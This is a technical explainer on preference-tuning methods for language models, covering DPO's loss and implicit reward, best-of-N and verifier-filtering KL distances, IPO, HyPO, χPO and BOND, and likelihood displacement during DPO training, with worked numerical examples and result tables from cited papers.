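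Suppose β = 0.1 and training has brought the chosen completion's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected one's to −3. The margin is Δ = 5, so βΔ = 0.5. The modelled preference probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.474, and the weight is 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. The table compares this pair with others at the same β.

| Margin Δ | βΔ | Modelled preference probability | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
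| −5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

At Δ = 5, the chosen completion is 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one is one-twentieth as likely. The odds between them have shifted by a factor of 148, but the formula gives only a 62% preference because β shrinks the margin tenfold. A 90% preference would take a margin of 22 nats. Even that large a margin changes each token's probability by only 5 or 6% if each completion has 200 tokens and the change is spread evenly over both.

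When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's without the DPO weight, they found that the language model could degenerate into useless text. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can always be reduced by making the rejected response less likely, whereas the DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows.

It does not fade to exactly zero, however. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give a formula for where perfect training would end. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen completion, the optimal margin is

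$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At β = 0.1, the optimal margin is therefore 5 for a pair on which 62% of raters agree, and 8.5 for a 70/30 split. If every rater would always choose the same completion, the optimal margin is infinite. The loss treats a single label per pair as unanimous agreement, although Chen and colleagues point out that one recorded vote is poor evidence of unanimity. An AI judge that returns the same verdict on every run does produce unanimous labels. In both cases the formula sets no finite margin, so when the margin stops growing depends on the developer's schedule.

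### The implicit reward

The implicit reward is $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. It is positive for completions that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The last column of the leaf table gives its values for the optimal policy, each 3.93 below the judge's score.

Preference data cannot determine this offset, β log Z, because they depend only on differences between rewards. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, since it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that every set of equivalent reward functions includes one of the form β log(π/π_ref), which is the one for which Z equals 1.

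The constant generally differs from prompt to prompt, so implicit rewards, like the reward-model scores in RAFT, can be compared only within a prompt. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected completions, so log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same loss as +2 and −3. A chosen completion can therefore become less likely while the loss improves.

### What the derivation assumes

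The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each completion a single strength. Rafailov and colleagues extend the method to Plackett-Luce models, which cover rankings of more than two completions but also assign each one a single strength. An AI judge whose verdict depends on which completion comes first does not fit these models unless the developer averages over both orders.

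The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent π\* and that training finds it. It allows the policy to be any probability distribution, so the probability of one completion can change without affecting the others except through rescaling. A neural network computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so a training step that raises the probability of one sentence also changes the probabilities of thousands of related ones. Training also usually stops after a few passes over the data, well short of the optimum.

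The third requirement is that the preference pairs cover the completions that matter. If the dataset in the leaf example compares only the best and worst answers, with enough repeated labels to establish the 0.97 probability, the optimal policy in the table fits those labels exactly. So does a policy that produces the first completion 10% of the time, the second 5%, the vague third one 84.7% and the last 0.27%, because the ratio between first and last is the same. Its average score is 3.1, which is lower than the untrained model's 3.25. The original objective would rule this policy out because it includes every completion the policy might write, but the DPO loss includes only those in the dataset. With incomplete data, minimising the loss no longer guarantees the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and whether β limits the divergence in practice has to be tested.

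Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model, because these best cover what the policy is likely to write at the start of training. When a public dataset's source model is unavailable, they first run SFT on the chosen completions and use the result as the reference model. This reduces, but does not remove, the mismatch between the reference model and the data. Recipes that collect completions from dozens of other models, such as the one behind the OLMo 3 data, depart further from the original setting.

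### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to six billion parameters. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that most RLHF systems used at the time.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference labels and also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure reward and KL divergence directly. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

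The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. When human raters compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. SFT on only the chosen summaries, the baseline closest to RFT, hardly improved on the starting model.

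On the third task, single-turn dialogue, DPO did about as well as sampling 128 completions per query and returning the one that a reward model scored highest. Among the methods that didn't need such heavy sampling, only DPO beat the chosen answers in the dataset. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model, so this task doesn't provide a real comparison between DPO and PPO.

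These results made a strong case for such a simple method, but they did not settle whether DPO was better than reinforcement learning, because the models were small and GPT-4 did most of the judging, with win rates that varied with the wording of its prompt. Lambert recalls that people did not find data and settings that worked until about the autumn of 2023, after which models such as Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 made DPO popular.

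### Implicit rewards on unseen completions

The DPO paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. This is exactly true in the derivation, where the optimal policy and the reward determine each other up to a constant. The derivation does not show whether the log-ratios of a real trained policy make a good reward model. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO would generalise compared with an explicit reward model, which is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single score.

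Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference pairs and measured how often each scored the chosen completion higher. They used three models, with two or seven billion parameters, and three training datasets. They tested each reward model on unseen pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaging their nine combinations of model and training dataset gives an accuracy of 76.7% for the implicit reward and 76.6% for the explicit one on the original dataset. On the other datasets, the averages are 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. Accuracy fell by more than ten points for both types, so the change of dataset mattered much more than the type of reward model.

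The implicit reward sometimes scored higher than the explicit model. When Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, its implicit reward averaged 60.1% on the RewardBench test suite, against 56.3% for the explicit model. With training data from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the explicit model scored higher, at 68.5% against 61.6%.

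A few points of accuracy can matter when the reward model labels further training data. Lin and colleagues experimented with one small model, Gemma-2B. After ordinary DPO, it won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark, after a correction for length. They then ran two further rounds, in which they sampled eight completions per prompt from the current policy, scored them and trained on the best and the worst. This raised the win rate to 13.9% when a separate reward model scored the completions, but only to 11.1% when the scores came from the policy's own implicit rewards, so the gain with the separate reward model was about four times as large.

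### Why the implicit reward generalises differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, present evidence against the natural explanation that the implicit reward has a harder job. On this explanation, the policy must make a correct answer more likely to give it a high reward, and writing a correct solution is often harder than recognising one. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once, from orderings that fail to form one. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet the same policy never generated a correct cycle.

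A policy can be a good implicit reward model but a poor generator, because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, not how high that probability is. For example, if training raises the probability of a correct solution from $10^{-31}$ to $10^{-30}$, the solution gets a positive reward, but the policy will almost never generate it.

Razin and colleagues argue that this weakness arises because the implicit reward depends on exact wording. If the chosen answer about the leaves begins "Chlorophyll breaks down", training raises the probability of "Chlorophyll" as the opening word and must take that probability from other openings, possibly including "The", which begins the equally good answer "The green pigment decays". An explicit reward model instead scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be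 similar for sentences with similar meanings, so raising the score of one answer tends to raise the score of its paraphrase.

In a controlled test, the researchers trained four small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. This is much worse than guessing, which fits the explanation that raising the probability of one wording can lower that of its synonyms. The researchers also prove that, for one-token answers and assuming the internal representations stay fixed, an implicit reward does no better than chance on tokens absent from the training data.

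Their tests on ordinary data, with six models of one to eight billion parameters, show a more mixed pattern.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Unseen pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
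| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Unseen pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse on paraphrases and translations, as the explanation predicts, but it did ten points better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for that advantage. They also found a large gap on familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues had found almost none. The studies used different models, which may account for some of the disagreement. Together they support preferring explicit reward models when the wording of answers will change, as it does when a policy keeps training on its own output, but they do not show that implicit rewards are worse everywhere.

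A more recent result supports the same conclusion. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 DPO model scored 55.4 on average, while Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model of the same size, scored 70.0. This is weaker evidence because the two also differ in their base models and training data.

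### Rewarding a completion without making it likely

The implicit reward can also rank a pair correctly while the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected completion. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected completion a log-probability 10 nats higher than the chosen one, perhaps because it is shorter. With a margin of 5 nats, the implicit reward is higher for the chosen completion, but the policy is still 148 times as likely to produce the rejected one. The chosen completion becomes more likely only when the margin exceeds 10 nats, which at β = 0.1 means the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.693 to below 0.313.

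Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-tuned models assign a higher probability to the chosen completion than to the rejected one. For most models and datasets, the figure was below 60%. On one validation set, the seven-billion-parameter DPO versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2 both scored 42%. Length explains part of this, because chosen answers are often longer and long completions have lower probabilities, but adjusting for length raised the scores only to 54% and 53%. For the values of β the researchers considered, perfect optimisation would have given at least 86% with or without this adjustment, so the low scores also reflect how far training stops from the theoretical optimum.

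They then tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during DPO training on Anthropic's dataset. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the margin on pairs already ranked correctly.

Chen and colleagues argue that this ranking matters more in practice than the implicit reward's, because users receive samples from the policy, not from the log-ratios. But the two completions in a pair are a tiny fraction of what a policy might write, and a model can improve its answers without making a particular chosen text more likely than the rejected one. The researchers also do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the win rate (the share of comparisons that the model's answers won) rose together while the policy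 stayed close to the reference model. As training moved the parameters further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They suggest that widening the margins too far damages the general writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining.

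## How far each method moves the model

KL divergence from the reference model measures how far either method moves the model. In theory, DPO can move it further than plain RFT, even though DPO's derivation includes a penalty on this distance and plain RFT has no such term. The number of samples N limits how far best-of-N selection can move the model, but the DPO loss can leave the distance unlimited at any β.

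### The distance that N allows

Give each completion a percentile rank $u$, the share of the reference model's output that scores lower. If there are no ties and every completion has a tiny probability, the ranks of random completions spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N ranks below $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$, so the winners' ranks have density $Nu^{N-1}$. This density is also the ratio of a completion's new probability to its old one. The average of $\log u$ over the winners is $-1/N$, so the KL divergence is

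$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If no completion has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With N = 16 and δ = $10^{-6}$, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is practically exact for long, varied answers.

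The formula overestimates how far the model moves when the model has few plausible answers. A model with two equally likely outputs can move at most log 2 = 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. In tests with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was already too high at N of about 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" If the four completions about autumn leaves were the only possible ones, best-of-4 would move the model 0.59 nats rather than the formula's 0.64, and best-of-100 would move it 1.39 rather than 3.62.

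Best-of-N also raises the probability of any single completion at most N-fold, because a completion can win only if it is among the N draws. This limit holds even if the judge scores the completion far too highly.

### Matching N to β

When the reward is a completion's percentile rank $u$, the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective multiplies each completion's reference probability by $e^{u/\beta}$ and rescales. The table gives the β at which this policy has the same KL as best-of-N. A policy's mean rank is also its win rate against the reference model.

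| N | KL in nats | Mean rank, best-of-N | Matching β | Mean rank, reweighted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.437 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.203 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.985 |

When N is 4 or more, the matching β is close to 1/(N+1). Choosing N therefore sets how far the model moves, much as choosing β does in theory, and best-of-N achieves nearly the highest possible win rate at that distance. Beirami and colleagues find the same near-optimal trade-off in small examples, even when the two policies assign quite different probabilities to individual answers.

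These values of β apply only to rewards between 0 and 1, and they do not apply to a DPO run. The match is also less close on other reward scales. If scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of 1.835 nats raises the average score by 1.92 standard deviations under reweighting but by 1.77 under best-of-16, because reweighting gives more weight to the rare completions with extreme scores. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate match for raw rewards, under what it calls strong assumptions. In that match, β depends on the spread of the scores and shrinks slowly as N grows.

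A score threshold gives a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL. If a share $w$ of completions passes, the accepted ones have a KL of $-\log w$ and a win rate of $1 - w/2$. At 1.835 nats, 16% pass and the win rate is 0.920, compared with 0.941 for best-of-16. However, the threshold uses less compute, since it needs an average of only 6.3 draws for each accepted completion rather than 16.

### Filtering with a verifier

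Filtering with a verifier is equivalent to applying a threshold to a pass/fail reward. It makes every completion that passes $1/p$ times as likely as before, where $p$ is the pass rate, so the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is $-\log p$. At a pass rate of 25%, this is 1.39 nats.

The filtered distribution is also the limit of the KL-penalised optimum as β approaches zero. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the optimal policy's success rate is

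$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

For p = 25%, this gives 48% at β = 1, 71% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.2, while filtering gives 100%. At β = 0.5, the penalised policy moves 0.47 nats, about a third as far as filtering does.

Under filtering, each prompt's pass rate determines how far the model moves, so the developer does not choose the distance. The required shift is 0.11 nats for a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time and 3.0 nats for one that it solves 5% of the time.

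### From the ideal target to a trained model

All these distances describe the distribution that the selected completions are drawn from. SFT trains the model on only a finite sample from that distribution, and the model may stop short of it or overshoot. In Chaudhry's experiment, perfect filtering on the test problems would have given 100% accuracy, but a single round of RFT on other prompts hardly improved on the base model. The shortfall reflects both an imperfect fit to the training data and imperfect generalisation to new problems.

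Overshooting is possible because the SFT loss does not include N. Suppose the winner of 16 draws has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −71 under the reference model. A policy that always produced this response would be 71 nats from the reference on that prompt, whereas sampling the best of 16 gives a distance of only 1.8 nats. The distance after training also depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, so a developer who trains for many epochs on one winner per prompt cannot rely on a small N to keep the model close to the reference.

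Repeated rounds also move the model further. The best of four completions, each already the best of four, is the best of 16, so two ideal rounds of best-of-4 move the model 1.835 nats. Five rounds amount to best-of-1,024, or 5.9 nats. With ideal filtering by a verifier, a second round changes nothing because every completion already passes after the first.

### One-sided labels and IPO

DPO's β is supposed to directly control how far the model moves from the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) argues that β loses this role when labels always favour the same completion in a pair. The optimal margin is then infinite, so the optimal policy gives the other completion a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

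A small sample can make a preference look unanimous when it isn't. If 80% of raters prefer one completion, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time. The researchers think RLHF is less affected because its reward model never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the labels perfectly. This underfitting keeps the final policy closer to the reference model. DPO loses this benefit because it has no separate reward model.

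Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force. The loss for one pair reduces to a squared error around a finite target margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Unlike the DPO loss, it rises again once the margin passes the target. For a dataset that compares only two completions, in both orders and with repeated labels, the optimal margins at β = 0.1 are as follows:

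| Share of labels for the chosen completion | Optimal margin, DPO | Optimal margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

IPO's objective is closely related to best-of-N. IPO rewards a completion for its probability of beating a random completion from the source of the pairs. If that source is the reference model and the judge always prefers the completion with the higher score, this probability is the completion's percentile rank among the reference model's completions. IPO at β = 0.059 then has almost the same ideal target as best-of-16.

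However, the policy can reach an infinite margin by moving only a finite distance. If two completions are equally likely and the rejected one's probability falls to zero, the policy has moved only 0.69 nats, as far as a verifier with a 50% pass rate would move it. The risk of a large move grows with the number of completions that the labels rule out. If a perfectly consistent judge compared every possible completion, DPO's optimum would be the single best answer, which might be 71 nats away.

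Training also stops before the margin becomes infinite, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping is a further restraint. The margin at a given loss still depends on β. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of 46 nats at β = 0.1 but only 9.2 at β = 0.5. In practice, β and the training schedule together determine how far the model moves.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO doesn't fully restore the penalty either. IPO's loss, like DPO's, controls the difference between the two log-ratios but not their individual values, so the probabilities of both completions can fall almost to zero while completions outside the pair become more likely.

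### Completions that the pairs do not cover

RLHF applies its KL penalty to completions the policy generates, whereas DPO's loss covers only completions in the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can therefore leave the KL divergence from the reference model unbounded, even when the implicit reward is almost correct on the data.

Their construction has three possible completions, of which the reference model produces only two. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.05 too low on both, a small error, and β = 0.1. Each of the two then has $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 39% goes to the third completion, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. A neural language model doesn't assign exactly zero probability, but the divergence can still be very large. If the third completion had a reference log-probability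 of −71 and the other two were equally good, the divergence would be about 27 nats.

RLHF avoids this outcome if its reward model returns only values between −R and R. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the unchanged reference model. It can gain at most 2R in reward, so its KL from the reference model cannot exceed 2R/β. The limit is loose (20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1), but DPO has no comparable limit because its implicit reward can take any value. Song and colleagues prove that DPO comes close to the optimal policy only if the reference model gives reasonable probability to every completion any candidate policy might produce. For RLHF, the reference model needs to cover only the policies within the KL limit.

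Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh completions from the policy, which need no labels. They compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit-post summaries of at most 53 tokens, with GPT-4 as the judge and three training runs per setting.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
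| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The smaller DPO model moved about as far as ideal best-of-N selection would at N of nearly $10^{20}$. These results come from one task and one training recipe, so they don't give a typical distance for DPO, but they do show that its built-in penalty can permit a very large one. HyPO reduced the distance and won more comparisons, although Song and colleagues note that its win rate was still lower than PPO's. When they trained the larger model for five epochs, HyPO also limited KL growth better than DPO.

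The worst case arguably ignores how neural networks generalise. The proof allows probability to move to any completion the data does not cover, but a network's shared parameters link each completion's probability to those of similar completions. In Song and colleagues' example with a simple linear model, DPO can raise the probability of the best answer even though it never appears in the data. The policy improves even as the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected completions fall. Whether incomplete coverage does harm therefore depends on whether the network extrapolates in the right direction, which the DPO loss does not measure.

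### When the KL penalty itself is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, go further and argue that a KL penalty is too weak even if training enforces it. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare completion adds little to it. A policy that raises one completion from a probability of $10^{-6}$ to 10% and shrinks all others in proportion has a KL divergence of only 1.06 nats from the original model. Best-of-16 has a larger divergence, even though it can make no completion more than 16 times as likely and this policy makes one 100,000 times as likely. The preference data would contain almost no evidence about that completion.

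An example illustrates the risk. A reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers have a probability of 5% each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the remaining 40% of the output is also worth 0. With ten preference pairs, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, which then gives no evidence of which one is good. If training assigns their values the wrong way round, DPO's formula at β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare answer a probability of 94%, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03.

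Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. This adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio rather than its logarithm and so penalises large increases far more heavily. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a completion's probability can rise by a factor of up to about 22,000 under the KL optimum, but only about 11 under χPO's. In the example, with the same wrong guess, χPO gives the worthless answer a probability of 26% and the safe one 72%, for an average reward of 0.36.

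A larger β also helps DPO here. At β = 0.5, the worthless answer gets only 17%. But a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model even where the data are reliable. In this example, DPO over-optimises whenever β is at or below $1/(2\log n)$ for $n$ pairs. That limit falls very slowly as data accumulate, while χPO can safely reduce β in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that no β gives DPO a comparable guarantee. In theory, adding an SFT loss on completions from the reference model does not fix this either.

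The guarantee for χPO assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and a policy that can represent the optimum. It also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and the χPO paper gives no method for choosing it from the data. χPO therefore offers a better form of penalty, but the developer still has to find the right strength.

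### Training towards the best-of-N distribution

Best-of-N has a bounded distance and a good trade-off, but using it to answer users requires N completions for every prompt. Distillation trains a policy to produce similar output in one attempt. RFT on the winners is the simplest version, but the best-of-N formula also supplies a target for the completions that lose. A completion of rank $u$ should end with a log-ratio of

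$$\log N + (N-1)\log u$$

For N = 16, the top completion should become 16 times as likely, and a median-ranked completion about 2,000 times less likely.

These targets also show why a DPO margin is a poor measure of distance. Under the ideal best-of-4 policy, the log-ratios of the best and worst of four samples differ by 5.5 nats on average. Under the ideal best-of-16 policy, those of the best and worst of 16 samples differ by 49.8 nats on average, although the policy's KL is only 1.8 nats. Most of the margin comes from the losing completion, which adds almost nothing to the KL because the policy almost never produces it.

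*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) trains the policy to match the best-of-N distribution using a mixture of two KL divergences. The forward divergence, which SFT on the winners minimises, averages over the target's completions and penalises the policy for giving any of them low probability. The backward divergence averages over the policy's own completions and penalises it for producing text that is rare under the target. An iterative version updates the model that supplies the N samples during training. The effect of picking the best of a few samples compounds over the rounds, so this version can approach a large N without drawing that many samples at once. On Gemma models, *BOND* reports better results than other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks.

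*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) treats best-of-N and the policies from preference training as members of one mathematical family, then trains a model to imitate best-of-N. It reports higher win rates than other training methods, with smaller changes to aspects of the answers that the judge doesn't score.

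## How DPO training fails, and the proposed remedies

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected completions, so log-ratios of −4 and −9 give the same loss as +2 and −3. But at −4 the policy is 55 times less likely than the reference model to produce the chosen completion, and the lost probability has moved to unlabelled text.

This failure is called likelihood displacement. DPO can also train a policy past the point where its answers are best, make answers longer without improving them, and leave a model unable to take a view it was not trained to favour.

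### Likelihood displacement in one-word answers

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen completions while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability shifts to answers as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

The researchers produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They ran SFT on the preferred word, then DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table shows the largest average fall in the chosen word's probability.

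| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

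The first row is harmless, since lowercase "yes" means the same thing. In the other rows, the two words had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. In the OLMo runs, this shift towards the opposite meaning was temporary. "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average by the fifth training step, but by the 25th step nearly all the gains had gone to spellings of "no".

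### Where the probability goes

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal state and that token's vector. When each response is a single token, DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The tokens whose vectors align best with this difference therefore rise most in score, and the chosen token may not be among them.

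Suppose each word's vector has two coordinates, one for negation and one for ordinary tone. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2.5, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 2), because their shared negation mostly cancels. Moving the state by this difference raises the score of "No" by 1, raises that of "Yes" by 3 and lowers that of "Never" by 3.25. The margin between "No" and "Never" therefore grows by 4.25 nats, as the loss requires. But if the probabilities started at 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", they end at 53%, 46% and 0.04%.

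For longer completions, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar the two completions look to the model. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the chosen completion and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by sorting two public preference datasets by score, taking groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and training a model on each group. On the first dataset, UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores showed more displacement, without exception. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made the chosen completions much less likely, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other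 did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected completion was often longer than the chosen one, because dot products between internal states are mostly positive and a longer rejected completion adds more of them to the score.

Another explanation is that when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely completion, it can also shift probability from other completions to the most likely one. Suppose the next token is A with probability 70%, B with 20%, C with 9% or the rejected token R with 1%. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of R reduces R's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 2, A rises to 87%, B falls to 9%, C to 3% and R to 0.04%. R falls by less than one percentage point, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C. Ren and Sutherland (2025) called this the squeezing effect.

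DPO also raises the probability of the chosen completion, which partly prevents squeezing. Where the two completions share all their preceding text, the upward and downward steps cancel for every token except the chosen and rejected ones, provided that the model can adjust each token's score independently. After the completions diverge, the preceding tokens differ, so no direct upward step offsets the squeeze along the rejected completion. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks well below the chosen ones. DPO gives these pairs less weight, but often not little enough to suppress their noisy gradients. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from SFT and DPO to GRPO and derives a score for finding harmful tokens before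 the model trains on them.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that analyses of single training steps reveal little about how the upward push on chosen completions and the downward push on rejected ones interact over thousands of steps. They took the answers of a fully trained DPO model and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each push moved the policy towards those answers. On new prompts from the training distribution, the upward push accounted for most of this movement, and the downward push showed no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from another dataset, the upward push contributed more at first, and the downward push contributed more later. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on rejected completions may therefore help DPO generalise. They also report better results from methods that change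 the balance between the two pushes during training.

### A lopsided gradient

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-Properties* that three things happen during DPO training: the rejected completion's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected completions, and probability disperses over unseen ones. Their argument uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions, $\pi(y_c)$ and $\pi(y_r)$. The derivative for the rejected completion is $\pi(y_c)/\pi(y_r)$ times as large as the one for the chosen completion, so if the chosen completion has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003, it is 100 times as large. It grows without limit as the rejected completion's probability approaches zero.

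This argument overstates the effect on a neural network. Training changes the parameters rather than the probabilities directly, and a small change in the parameters moves a completion's probability in proportion to that probability. The small probability therefore cancels the large derivative, which leaves the weight βσ(−βΔ) on both log-probabilities. Likely and unlikely tokens still behave differently, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability. A chosen token at 95% gets a factor of 0.05, while a rejected token at 5% gets 0.95. The chosen token's log-probability can rise only slightly before the token reaches 100%, while the rejected token's can keep falling.

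Yan and colleagues observed all three parts in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the unseen ones became more likely. The effect was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started at 12% probability, as they might if the policy had written them, and the probability of the best response then peaked at about 60%. The effect was worse when one or both groups started at 2%, to imitate completions from other models. The toy model was designed to amplify the effect and was trained for up to 2,000 epochs, so the results show that the process can occur but not how severe it is in a normal run.

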